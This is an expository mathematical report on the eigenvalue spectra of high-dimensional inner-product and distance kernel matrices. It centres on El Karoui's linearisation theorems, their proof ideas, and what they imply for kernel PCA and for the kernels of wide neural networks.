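# Random-matrix limits of inner-product kernel matrices and wide neural networks

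## What is an inner-product kernel matrix, and what do its eigenvalues tell us?

An inner-product kernel matrix is a table of similarities between data points. For n points X_1, ..., X_n, each a list of p numbers, the entry in row i and column j is f(X_i'X_j/p). Here X_i'X_j is the inner product of the two points (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), and f is a fixed function of one variable. Kernel methods are statistical procedures that use these matrices to find nonlinear patterns with linear algebra. The same matrices appear in the theory of wide neural networks.

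Random matrix theory is the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) gives its central result on kernel matrices. When n and p tend to infinity while the ratio c = n/p tends to a constant, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of a constant matrix, a multiple of the matrix for linear f, and a multiple of the identity. Most later work keeps to this proportional regime, though some concerns the polynomial regime, where n grows like a fixed power of p.

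### Three points in four dimensions

Let p = 4 and take the points X_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1), X_2 = (1, 1, 1, −1) and X_3 = (1, 1, −1, −1). Each has squared length 4. The inner product of X_2 with each of the other two points is 2, and the inner product of X_1 and X_3 is 0. Dividing these values by p gives the Gram matrix, with rows (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1), which is the kernel matrix for f(t) = t. If X is the n-by-p matrix with the data points as rows, the Gram matrix is XX'/p.

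Now apply f(t) = e^t to every entry. The rows become (2.72, 1.65, 1), (1.65, 2.72, 1.65) and (1, 1.65, 2.72).

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1.71, 1 and 0.29, while the exponential kernel matrix has eigenvalues 5.60, 1.72 and 0.83. The largest eigenvalue increases mostly because e^0 = 1, so even orthogonal points get an entry of 1. This gives the matrix a large constant part, and its top eigenvector is close to the vector with equal entries.

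### What the eigenvalues are for

The oldest use is principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which data vary most. These directions are eigenvectors of the p-by-p matrix X'X (for centred data), which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix XX', so the Gram matrix can be used instead. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) replaces the Gram matrix with a kernel matrix, which extends the analysis to nonlinear features without computing them. Its example is the set of all products of five pixels in a 16-by-16 image, nearly ten billion features if a pixel may occur more than once in a product. The kernel f(t) = t^5 gives the inner products between these feature vectors (up to a constant) by raising one number to the fifth power for each pair of images.

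Ridge regression uses all the eigenvalues. It fits labels y by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, write its solution in terms of the Gram matrix alone. With a kernel matrix M and a penalty γ, the fitted values at the data points are M(M + γI)^(−1) y, where I is the identity matrix. The fit therefore keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. In the exponential example with γ = 0.5, the three fractions are 92, 77 and 63 percent. The penalty most strongly suppresses patterns along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

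Similarly, gradient descent reduces error faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. Suppose a model is linear in some features, and let K be their Gram matrix on the training points. If the weights follow continuous-time gradient descent on half the squared error, the vector r of training errors obeys dr/dt = −Kr. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore decays like e^(−tλ). For the three-point Gram matrix, the slowest component takes almost six times as long as the fastest to shrink by a given factor.

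### How a random network produces a kernel

A neural network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

g(x) = (1/√N) · Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where σ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. Draw the entries of every w_j independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/p, freeze them, and train only the a_j. What remains is a linear model in N random features. The inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs x and y is the average of σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·y) over the N neurons, and as N grows the law of large numbers takes this average to

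E[σ(w·x)σ(w·y)].

This expectation depends only on the lengths of x and y and their inner product, because the pair (w·x, w·y) is jointly normal with variances |x|²/p and |y|²/p and covariance x·y/p. If all points have squared length p, both variances equal one and only the covariance is free. The kernel is then f(x·y/p), where f(t) is the expected value of σ(U)σ(V) for two standard normal variables U and V with correlation t. So an infinitely wide random layer yields an inner-product kernel matrix, and the activation function determines f. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016) call f the dual activation in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*. They also show that, for smooth bounded activations and for the rectifier max(x, 0), a number of neurons proportional to 1/ε² brings the entry for a given pair of inputs within ε of its limit with high probability.

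The kernel still depends only on the inner product t when a random bias is added inside σ. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) uses such a kernel, with a normal bias of variance β² and weights scaled down to keep the total variance fixed. The correlation of the two neuron inputs then becomes β² + (1 − β²)t.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) lists "random features kernel", "conjugate kernel" and "NNGP kernel" (for neural network Gaussian process) as names for the same object. This report follows Fan and Wang's *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) in using "conjugate kernel" for the Gram matrix of the features produced by the last hidden layer of a network of any finite width.

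If all the weights train, the relevant matrix is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the Gram matrix of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. As Fan and Wang explain, the equation dr/dt = −Kr then holds at every instant with the current NTK as K. In very wide networks the NTK hardly changes during training, so r again decays exponentially along each eigenvector. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) explains that the training error falls exponentially as long as the network stays near its linear approximation in the weights, at a rate controlled by the smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK.

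### Hermite polynomials

To get from σ to f one needs a convenient way to expand functions of a normal variable. The normalised Hermite polynomials are what the Gram-Schmidt procedure makes of 1, x, x², ... when the inner product of two functions is the expected value of their product at a standard normal variable ξ. The first four are

h_0(x) = 1, h_1(x) = x, h_2(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, h_3(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6.

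Any σ for which E[σ(ξ)²] is finite has an expansion a_0h_0 + a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + ..., and the numbers a_k = E[σ(ξ)h_k(ξ)] are its Hermite coefficients. The coefficient a_0 is the mean of σ(ξ), and a_1 is the slope of the best linear fit to σ under the normal distribution. This slope generally differs from the derivative of σ at zero. The squares of the coefficients add up to E[σ(ξ)²].

These polynomials suit the problem because of one identity. For standard normal U and V with correlation t, the expected value of h_k(U)h_m(V) is t^k if k = m and zero otherwise. All the cross terms in E[σ(U)σ(V)] therefore vanish, and what Daniely and colleagues obtain is a power series with nonnegative coefficients:

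f(t) = a_0² + a_1² t + a_2² t² + ...

We can check this with σ(x) = x². Since x² = 1 + √2·h_2(x), the only nonzero coefficients are a_0 = 1 and a_2 = √2, so the kernel is 1 + 2t². This matches the familiar formula for E[U²V²].

### The histogram of eigenvalues and its transform

An n × n matrix with n in the thousands has too many eigenvalues to follow one at a time, so we study its spectral distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each eigenvalue. For many random matrices, this histogram approaches a fixed curve as n grows. The eigenvalues that form the curve are called the bulk, and those that lie apart from it are called outliers.

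Proofs rarely handle the histogram directly. They use its Stieltjes transform,

m(z) = (1/n) · Σ_i 1/(λ_i − z),

for complex z with positive imaginary part. This is the average diagonal entry of the inverse matrix (M − zI)^(−1), so one can study it without finding a single eigenvalue. It also loses nothing. At z = t + ib, the imaginary part of each term is a bump of width b centred on λ_i, and as b shrinks to zero, the imaginary part of m divided by π becomes the density at t.

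The Gram matrix of pure noise shows how this works. Let all coordinates of all points be independent with mean zero and variance one. Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, find the limit for normal data by setting one data point aside. A standard formula expresses the last diagonal entry of the inverse through the matrix of the other n − 1 points and the column of their inner products with the last one. Split each of the other points into its part along the last point and the remainder. The two parts are independent, the random terms average out, and the matrix of n − 1 points has nearly the same transform as the full one. For the Gram matrix with its diagonal kept, this leaves an equation with m on both sides:

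m = 1 / (1/(1 + cm) − z).

It is quadratic in m. For real z the square root in its solution is imaginary exactly when z lies between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)², and there the density is positive. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law:

density at t = √((b − t)(t − a)) / (2πct), with a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)².

If c > 1, there are more points than dimensions, the Gram matrix is singular, and a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues sits at zero. For c = 1/4 the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, and for c = 1 from 0 to 4. The spread is pure sampling noise, since the true variance is one in every direction. Only as c tends to zero do the eigenvalues gather at 1. (Many texts state the law for the covariance matrix X'X/n and the ratio p/n. The nonzero eigenvalues there are those of XX'/p divided by c.)

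The semicircle law is the counterpart for a symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent with mean zero and variance s²/n. Setting aside one row and column now gives m = 1/(−z − s²m), and the eigenvalue density is √(4s² − t²)/(2πs²) between −2s and 2s. A Gram matrix differs in that its entries depend on one another and its eigenvalues cannot be negative. But Cheng and Singer found that the eigenvalue histograms of certain nonlinear parts of a kernel matrix converge to a semicircle.

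### Two ways for matrices to be close

Claims that one large matrix "approaches" another come in two strengths. The stronger kind bounds the operator norm of their difference. For a symmetric matrix, this norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If the operator norm of M − K is at most ε, then by Weyl's inequality the j-th largest eigenvalue of M is within ε of the j-th largest eigenvalue of K, for every j. El Karoui adds that if this norm tends to zero, the eigenvalue histograms of M and K have the same limit, and their eigenvectors for well-separated eigenvalues align.

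Convergence of the histogram alone is a much weaker guarantee. A single eigenvalue has weight 1/n, so it can lie anywhere without affecting the limit, and Fan and Wang caution that their histogram theorems do not locate the largest and smallest eigenvalues. This is a serious gap for kernel PCA, which keeps only the top few.

Adding a low-rank matrix to M can greatly change its largest eigenvalue while barely changing the histogram of its eigenvalues. For example, the n-by-n matrix with every entry equal to 1 has one eigenvalue n and all others zero. If we add it to M, the new eigenvalues interlace with the old ones, so the number of eigenvalues below any given level changes by at most one. The fraction below that level therefore changes by at most 1/n, or r/n if the added matrix has rank r. With n = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue may jump from 4 to about 1,000 while the bulk stays where it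 was. Cheng and Singer use this fact to set the mean of the kernel entries to zero, which is valid for studying the histogram but would be wrong for the operator norm.

A low-rank term need not produce an outlier, however. Take a semicircle noise matrix W with s = 1 and add θvv', where v is a fixed unit vector and θ > 0. A number z outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of the sum if 1 + θ·v'(W − zI)^(−1)v = 0. Because v is independent of W, the quadratic form is close to m(z), and the condition becomes m(z) = −1/θ. Substituting this into the semicircle equation gives z = θ + 1/θ. To the right of the bulk, m lies between −1 and 0, so a solution exists only for θ > 1. For example, θ = 2 moves the top eigenvalue to 2.5, while θ = 0.5 leaves it at the edge of the bulk, at 2.

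This threshold is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) establishes it, along with a matching transition in the eigenvectors, for a wide class of random matrices. *Outlier eigenvalues and eigenvectors of generalized Wigner matrices with finite-rank perturbations* (2026) addresses noise whose variance differs from entry to entry.

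### The picture before 2010

Until El Karoui's paper, the theory of kernel matrices held the dimension fixed and let only the number of points grow. Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito trace the problem back to work by Vladimir Koltchinskii and Evarist Giné around 2000. In this setting, points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution P, and any symmetric function h(x, y) can replace f(x'y/p). The continuous analogue of the kernel matrix is the integral operator H, where (Hg)(x) is the average of h(x, y)g(y) over y drawn from P.

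In *Random matrix approximation of spectra of integral operators*, Koltchinskii and Giné (2000) divide the kernel matrix by n, delete its diagonal, and compare its ordered eigenvalues with those of H. The sum of the squared differences tends to zero with probability one if and only if h(X, Y)² has a finite mean for independent X and Y. Under stronger conditions, they obtain rates of convergence and limiting distributions for the errors.

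To sketch the proof, suppose h is a finite sum of terms λ_r φ_r(x)φ_r(y), where the φ_r are orthonormal eigenfunctions of H. Evaluating each φ_r at the n data points and dividing by √n gives a vector. By the law of large numbers, these vectors become orthonormal as n grows, so the kernel matrix divided by n has eigenvalues close to the λ_r. A general h needs infinitely many terms, so the proof also requires truncating the sum and showing that the remaining terms contribute little.

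In this setting, the choice of f affects both the eigenvalues and the eigenfunctions. Suppose the points are drawn uniformly at random from a circle of radius √2 in the plane, so that X_i'X_j/p is the cosine of the angle between two points. For f(t) = t, the operator has two nonzero eigenvalues, both 1/2. For f(t) = t², it has three, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the eigenfunctions are a constant and the sine and cosine of twice the point's angle. The top eigenvectors of the kernel matrix capture patterns that no linear method would find, which is the usual justification for kernel PCA.

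The argument breaks down when p grows with n, even for the linear kernel f(t) = t. If the coordinates are independent standard normals, the eigenfunctions of H are the p coordinates, each with eigenvalue 1/p. By the fixed-dimension theorem, the p nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix should then all lie near n/p. With p = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the prediction is 10,000, close to the Marchenko-Pastur edges of 9,801 and 10,201. With n = 4p, the prediction is 4, but the true eigenvalues spread from 1 to 9. The law of large numbers still holds for each pair of coordinate vectors, but there are about p² pairs, each with an error of order 1/√n, and the combined error no longer vanishes. El Karoui, who knew of no earlier work on kernel matrices in which p grows with n, warned that predictions from low-dimensional heuristics would be "quite wildly wrong" in this setting.

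## What did El Karoui prove in 2010?

El Karoui proved four theorems that make the linear approximation of kernel matrices precise. Theorem 2.1 (for inner products) and Theorem 2.2 (for distances) bound the error in operator norm, but they require data built from independent coordinates. Theorems 2.3 and 2.4 allow a wider range of data but describe only the histogram of eigenvalues.

### The theorem for inner products

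Suppose that each data point has the form X_i = Σ^(1/2)Y_i. The p coordinates of Y_i are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and variance one, and Σ is the covariance matrix of X_i. Write τ = trace(Σ)/p for the average variance of a coordinate. Theorem 2.1 concerns the matrix M with entries f(X_i'X_j/p) and makes these assumptions:

- n/p and p/n stay bounded as both numbers grow.
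- The largest eigenvalue of Σ stays bounded, and τ tends to a finite limit.
- The coordinates of Y_i have a finite absolute moment of order 4 + ε, for some ε > 0.
- f has three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near the limit of τ.

Then the operator norm of M − K tends to zero in probability, where

K = [f(0) + f''(0)·trace(Σ²)/(2p²)]·11' + f'(0)·XX'/p + υI,

υ = f(τ) − f(0) − f'(0)τ.

Here 1 stands for the vector of n ones, so 11' is the matrix with every entry equal to 1.

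The smoothness conditions on f apply only near 0 and τ because, under these assumptions, the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix converge uniformly to 0 and the diagonal entries converge uniformly to τ. With Σ = I, for example, τ = 1, so f could jump at t = 0.5 without affecting the result.

K depends on f only through f(0), f'(0), f''(0) and f(τ). For Σ = I, the exponential e^t and the cubic 1 + t + t²/2 + 0.218t³ agree in these values up to rounding, so their kernel matrices become indistinguishable in operator norm.

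### What each term does to the eigenvalues

The identity term shifts every eigenvalue by υ and does not change the eigenvectors. The number υ is f(τ) minus the value at τ of the tangent line to f at 0. It is positive if f is strictly convex, but it can be negative for other f.

The Gram term gives the bulk its shape. When Σ = I this is the Marchenko-Pastur law, stretched by f'(0) and shifted by υ. For other covariances, suppose that the eigenvalue histogram of Σ tends to a limit H. Marchenko and Pastur's general equation, in the notation used here, then determines the Stieltjes transform m of the Gram matrix:

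m = 1 / ( ∫ λ dH(λ)/(1 + cλm) − z ).

If all the eigenvalues of Σ equal 1, the integral becomes 1/(1 + cm) and we recover the equation for pure noise.

The constant term has rank one, so it leaves the limiting histogram alone but can add an outlier of order n.

### The exponential kernel

Take f(t) = e^t, Σ = I and n = p. Then f and all its derivatives equal 1 at 0, τ = 1 and f(1) = e, so

K = (1 + 1/(2p))·11' + XX'/p + (e − 2)I.

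The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix fill the interval from 0 to 4, and the shift e − 2 is about 0.718, so the bulk of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues fills the interval from about 0.718 to 4.718. One eigenvalue lies far above this interval, near n + 2.2, because in the direction of the all-ones vector the constant term contributes n + 1/2, the Gram matrix about 1 and the identity term about 0.718. With n = p = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue is about 1,002 and the second largest about 4.7.

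With four times as many points as dimensions, three quarters of the eigenvalues lie near 0.718, and the rest of the bulk runs from 1.718 to 9.718.

The fixed-dimension theory divides the kernel matrix by n. In this example, that would leave one eigenvalue near 1 and send all the others to zero, so El Karoui uses a different scaling.

The same calculation works for other kernels. The table takes Σ = I and n = p throughout.

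| f(t) | υ | Bulk | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0 to 4 | none |
| e^t | 0.718 | 0.718 to 4.718 | about n + 2.2 |
| (1 + t)² | 1 | 1 to 9 | about n + 4 |
| tanh t | −0.238 | −0.238 to 3.762 | none |
| t² | 1 | all near 1 | about 2 |
| t³ | 1 | all near 1 | none |

El Karoui lists powers of 1 + t and the hyperbolic tangent among the kernel functions commonly used in practice. The tanh matrix has negative eigenvalues, so it cannot be a matrix of inner products in any feature space. The functions t² and t³ have zero slope at 0, so the Gram matrix drops out of the approximation. The cubic kernel matrix tends to the identity, whatever the ratio of n to p.

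The f''(0) part of the constant term matters mainly when f(0) = 0. Each of its entries is then of order 1/p, but its one nonzero eigenvalue is n times larger, which makes it comparable to the eigenvalues in the bulk. Whether it produces an outlier depends on a threshold like the one for the semicircle law. Take f(t) = t + at² with a > 0, normal data, Σ = I and n = p. The constant term has eigenvalue a, and an outlier of the sum of the constant and Gram terms must solve m(z) = −1/a, where m is now the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko-Pastur law. The upper edge of the bulk is at 4, where m(4) = −1/2, so there is a solution above the bulk only when a > 2, and it is z = a²/(a − 1). The shift υ = a then raises every eigenvalue by a. The kernel t + 3t² therefore has a bulk from 3 to 7 and an outlier at 7.5, while t + t² has a bulk from 1 to 5 and no outlier.

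### What closeness in operator norm gives

Weyl's inequality applies to every eigenvalue of M, even the one of size n. Earlier results on the largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices therefore carry over to kernel matrices.

The guarantee for eigenvectors is narrower. It covers only those whose eigenvalues, alone or in small groups, stay a fixed distance from the rest. These eigenvectors matter most for kernel PCA. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) points out that where kernel PCA is a reasonable choice, one expects a few large eigenvalues with a gap below them. Inside the bulk, neighbouring eigenvalues are typically about 1/n apart. An error that tends to zero can still be much larger than 1/n, and it can thoroughly mix neighbouring eigenvectors.

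The 2010 theorem gives no rate at which the error vanishes. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025) give one for normal data in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*. They divide the inner products by trace(Σ) instead of p and show that the corresponding approximating matrix has an error of order at most trace(Σ)^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For Σ = I this bound is about 1/√p, which is much larger than the spacing between eigenvalues in the bulk.

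### Kernels that depend on distance

Many popular kernels have entries f(|X_i − X_j|²/p). Because |X_i − X_j|² = |X_i|² + |X_j|² − 2X_i'X_j, such a kernel would reduce to an inner-product kernel if all the points had the same length. They usually do not, so Theorem 2.2 includes a vector ψ, with entries ψ_i = |X_i|²/p − τ, to account for the differences.

The theorem needs slightly more of the data, a finite moment of order 5 + ε. It also needs f to have three continuous derivatives near 2τ, the value around which the scaled squared distances between different points gather. There is no smoothness condition at 0, since the distance from a point to itself is exactly zero and every diagonal entry equals f(0). The theorem therefore covers f(t) = e^(−√t), which has infinite slope at 0. Its approximating matrix is

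K = f(2τ)·11' + f'(2τ)·[1ψ' + ψ1' − 2XX'/p] + ½f''(2τ)·[1(ψ∘ψ)' + (ψ∘ψ)1' + 2ψψ' + 4·trace(Σ²)/p²·11'] + υI,

υ = f(0) + 2τf'(2τ) − f(2τ),

where ψ∘ψ is the vector of squares ψ_i².

The Gram matrix now has the coefficient −2f'(2τ), which is positive when similarity decreases with distance. The terms in ψ are new, and some are large. The matrix 1ψ' + ψ1' has the two nonzero eigenvalues 1'ψ ± √n·|ψ|, which grow like √n because |ψ| is typically of order one. But all the terms other than the Gram matrix and the identity are built from the three vectors 1, ψ and ψ∘ψ, so their sum has rank at most three and cannot affect the limiting histogram. If Σ = I and every coordinate is +1 or −1, all the points have the same length, so ψ is zero.

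The Gaussian kernel f(t) = e^(−t/2) shows how the two theorems fit together. With Σ = I and n = p, the coefficient of the Gram matrix is 1/e and υ = 1 − 2/e, so the bulk runs from 0.264 to 1.736. These are the edges for the exponential inner-product kernel divided by e. The reason is the factorisation

exp(−|X_i − X_j|²/(2p)) = exp(−|X_i|²/(2p)) · exp(X_i'X_j/p) · exp(−|X_j|²/(2p)),

in which both outer factors are close to e^(−1/2).

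Dividing the squared distance by p is essential. El Karoui also considers the entries exp(−|X_i − X_j|²), without the division. If trace(Σ) grows fast enough with p, every squared distance between different points eventually exceeds trace(Σ), so every off-diagonal entry is below exp(−trace(Σ)). The operator norm of M − I is then at most n·exp(−trace(Σ)), which tends to zero very fast. For Σ = I and p = 100, a typical off-diagonal entry is around e^(−200). The matrix is practically the identity and contains no usable information about which points are similar.

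### More kinds of data, but only the histogram

Theorems 2.3 and 2.4 replace the assumption of independent coordinates with a concentration condition. El Karoui uses them to answer the objection that a linear result is hardly surprising when the data model, Σ^(1/2)Y_i, is itself linear. The condition applies to every function F whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. The probability that F(X_i) differs from its median by more than t must be at most C·exp(−κt^b), for fixed positive C and b. As p grows, κ may shrink, but not too fast. For b = 2, it may fall almost as fast as 1/√p.

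Many distributions without independent coordinates satisfy this condition. El Karoui's examples include:

- the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius √p, and linear images of it;
- densities e^(−U) for which U is sufficiently convex;
- centred Gaussian copulas, which apply the normal distribution function to each coordinate of a normal vector;
- uniform distributions on certain curved surfaces in p-dimensional space.

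Under this condition and the same assumptions on Σ, if f has two continuous derivatives near 0 and one near τ, then M has the same limiting histogram as f(0)·11' + f'(0)·XX'/p + υI (Theorem 2.3). Theorem 2.4 is the corresponding result for distances, with the matrix f(2τ)·11' − 2f'(2τ)·XX'/p + υI and the υ of Theorem 2.2.

The conclusion is weaker because the proof shows only that the sum of the squared entries of the error matrix is small compared with n. The squared errors of the ordered eigenvalues add up to no more than that sum, so most eigenvalues are accurate, but a few could be far off.

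Do and Vu (2012), in *The spectrum of random kernel matrices*, relaxed the conditions further, again for the histogram. When Σ = I, they require only that f be differentiable at 0 and continuous at 1. For distance kernels, differentiability at 2 is enough. Their result holds for independent coordinates with more than four moments, or under a stronger concentration condition than El Karoui's. The weaker smoothness condition matters for neural networks. For example, a random layer whose neurons output 1 for positive input and 0 otherwise has the infinite-width kernel 1/4 + arcsin(t)/(2π). Its slope is infinite at t = 1, so El Karoui's theorems don't apply, but Do and Vu's does for points on the sphere of radius √p.

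Do and Vu also conjectured that the result holds for every log-concave distribution with mean zero and covariance I, a class that includes suitably scaled uniform distributions on convex bodies. Bordenave (2012), in *On Euclidean random matrices in high dimension*, proved this for distance kernels when f is three times differentiable at 2. The proof uses little about log-concavity except that the lengths of the points concentrate, and Bordenave remarks that this concentration alone nearly always makes the kernel linear.

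### The consequence for kernel PCA

Kernel PCA centres the kernel matrix before computing its eigenvectors. It replaces M with HMH, where H = I − 11'/n subtracts the mean from each row and column. Multiplying by H cannot increase the operator norm, so HMH is at least as close to HKH as M is to K. And since H sends the all-ones vector to zero, the constant term disappears:

HKH = f'(0)·HXX'H/p + υH.

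The matrix HXX'H/p is the Gram matrix of the data with the sample mean subtracted, and ordinary PCA computes its eigenvectors. For f'(0) > 0, the kernel only changes each eigenvalue λ to f'(0)λ + υ, except for the zero eigenvalue that centring creates. El Karoui concludes that the algorithm "may essentially be performing a linear PCA despite appearances to the contrary".

For example, suppose the data have variance 10 in one direction and 1 in all others, with n = p. The standard formula for this model puts the top eigenvalue of the Gram matrix near 11.1 and the upper edge of the bulk at 4. The centred exponential kernel matrix has its top eigenvalue near 11.8, with asymptotically the same eigenvector. Kernel PCA therefore has the known defects of linear PCA in high dimensions, such as the upward bias that makes a variance of 10 appear as 11.1.

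A kernel with f'(0) = 0 does worse. With f(t) = t², for example, all the nonzero eigenvalues approach the same value after centring, so no direction stands out. The fifth-power kernel that Schölkopf, Smola and Müller used to motivate the method would fail in the same way on data of this kind. Kaushik and colleagues read El Karoui's theorem as "a type of curse of dimensionality for kernel methods".

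The conclusion needs a small qualification for distance kernels, because centring removes every term of K that contains the all-ones vector but leaves f''(2τ)·ψψ'. This term is a nonlinear feature, since ψ indicates which points are longer than average. Its eigenvalue is of order one, so it could in principle lie outside the bulk. In the Gaussian example above, with normal data, the term raises no eigenvalue by more than about 0.18, while the bulk is almost 1.5 wide.

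El Karoui draws similar conclusions for two related methods. Kernel independent component analysis, which is used to find statistically independent sources in mixed signals, solves an eigenvalue problem built from several kernel matrices. Its solution approaches that of the linearised problem if the smallest singular value of the linearised version stays away from zero. The Nyström method, which uses kernel matrices to approximate the eigenfunctions of the integral operator, can be unreliable in high dimensions. The older fixed-dimension theory still applies in geostatistics, where points have at most three coordinates.

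## Why does almost all of the nonlinearity disappear?

Independent random points in high dimensions are almost orthogonal and have almost equal lengths. The entries of the kernel matrix therefore depend on f only near 0 and τ, and a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. The hard part of El Karoui's proof is showing that n² small errors, one for each entry, do not add up to a large eigenvalue.

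The running example in this section has n = p = 1,000 and independent standard normal coordinates, so Σ = I and τ = 1.

### Lengths and inner products

Let s_ij = X_i'X_j/p. In the example, each off-diagonal s_ij is an average of 1,000 independent products with mean zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√1000, about 0.03. For general Σ, the variance is trace(Σ²)/p², which is at most of order 1/p because the largest eigenvalue of Σ stays bounded. The scaled squared length s_ii has mean τ, and its standard deviation in the example is √(2/p), about 0.045.

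The angle between two points is thus typically within two degrees of a right angle. Liao and Mahoney describe two such points and the origin as forming nearly an isosceles right triangle. Although a random vector in high dimensions is far from its mean, scalar quantities computed from it, such as its scaled length, are close to their own means.

The proof needs this for all pairs at once. In the example, the largest |s_ij| among the half million pairs is about 0.15, and so is the largest deviation of a squared length from 1. In general, if the coordinates of Y_i have m finite absolute moments, the largest deviation is at most p^(−1/2 + 2/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is negative only for m > 4, which is one reason the theorem requires slightly more than four moments.

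To prove this bound, El Karoui first truncates the data. There are np coordinates in total, a number of order p², and with m moments the largest of them is at most about p^(2/m). Setting anything larger to zero almost surely changes nothing once p is large. For independent bounded variables, a concentration inequality then says that large deviations of a quadratic form Y'AY/p have exponentially small probability. It also covers inner products, because Y_i'ΣY_j is a quadratic form in the vector of length 2p that stacks Y_i on top of Y_j. With tails this thin, and with n at most proportional to p, allowing for all n² pairs costs only the logarithmic factor. (Real data can violate the conclusion, for example when the points form tight clusters.)

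### Small entries are not enough

For i ≠ j, Taylor's theorem gives

f(s_ij) = f(0) + f'(0)s_ij + ½f''(0)s_ij² + (1/6)f'''(ξ_ij)s_ij³,

where ξ_ij lies between 0 and s_ij. This is where the proof uses the three derivatives near 0. A function with a kink or a jump at 0 has no such expansion and needs another method.

The squares are around 0.001 in the example, but their size alone doesn't determine their effect on the eigenvalues. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 0.001 has an eigenvalue of 1. If the entries have the same size but independent random signs, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.06.

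The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is a crude upper bound on the operator norm. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than the operator norm. The table gives both norms for the first three powers of s_ij in the example, with zeros on the diagonal.

| Off-diagonal entries | Typical size | Frobenius norm | Operator norm |
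|---|---|---|---|
| s_ij | 0.03 | 32 | 3 |
| s_ij² | 0.001 | 1.7 | 1 |
| s_ij³ | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For the k-th power, the Frobenius norm is of order n·p^(−k/2). In the proportional regime, it grows for k = 1, stays constant for k = 2 and vanishes for k ≥ 3. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, the Frobenius norm is enough to show that the third and higher powers are negligible, but the squares need a finer argument.

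### The squares

The squares are all positive, so their common mean, trace(Σ²)/p², is positive too. In the example this mean is 0.001, and the matrix of means has an eigenvalue near 1. El Karoui keeps the mean and multiplies it by f''(0)/2 to get the small correction to the constant term of K.

The remainder is the matrix V of centred squares, with entries s_ij² − trace(Σ²)/p² off the diagonal and zeros on it. In the example, these entries have standard deviation 0.0014, and V has Frobenius norm 1.4. This norm does not shrink as n and p grow together, but it is spread over 1,000 eigenvalues, so their typical size is 1.4/√1000, or about 0.045. If the entries were independent, then by the semicircle law, the largest eigenvalue would be twice that, about 0.09.

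The entries are not independent, since entries in the same row share a data point. *The Spectral Norm of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2015) shows that this dependence has little effect on the norm of such matrices. Once a finite-rank part is removed, the operator norm is asymptotically no larger than the edge of the limiting eigenvalue histogram. For V, the finite-rank part comes from small differences in length between the points. Its eigenvalues in the example are about ±0.045, too small to produce an outlier, so the norm of V is indeed about 0.09.

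El Karoui's own argument is less precise but needs much weaker assumptions on the data. It uses trace(V⁴), the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues, which is at least the fourth power of the operator norm. In the example, trace(V⁴) is below 0.01 because the 1,000 eigenvalues are small. Using trace(V²), the squared Frobenius norm, would give too weak a bound because it is about 2.

Written out, trace(V⁴) is the sum of the products V_ij·V_jk·V_kl·V_li over all choices of i, j, k and l. Since the diagonal of V is zero, neighbouring indices must differ, so each nonzero product has two, three or four distinct indices. El Karoui bounds the three groups separately:

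| Distinct indices | Number of products | Expected size of each, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | n⁴ | p^(−6) | p^(−2) |
| 3 | n³ | p^(−4) | p^(−1) |
| 2 | n² | p^(−2−4δ) | p^(−4δ) |

The four-index products depend on a cancellation. Each entry of V has size about 1/p, so a product of four has size p^(−4), and n⁴ of them could add up to something of order one. But fix X_i and X_k. The factor V_ij·V_jk then depends only on X_j, and V_kl·V_li only on X_l, so the two are independent and have the same mean. For normal data with Σ = I, that mean is

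[2(X_i'X_k)² + (|X_i|² − p)(|X_k|² − p)]/p⁴.

Both terms in the bracket are of order p, so the mean is of order p^(−3) rather than p^(−2). The expected product of all four entries is the average of the square of this mean, so it is of order p^(−6). For general data, El Karoui computes the mean from the second and fourth moments of the independent coordinates of Y_j. The second-order term is the only part of the proof that requires the model X_i = Σ^(1/2)Y_i.

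With three distinct indices, each product consists of two squared entries, such as V_ij²·V_ik². These products are positive, so they cannot cancel, but there are only about n³ of them.

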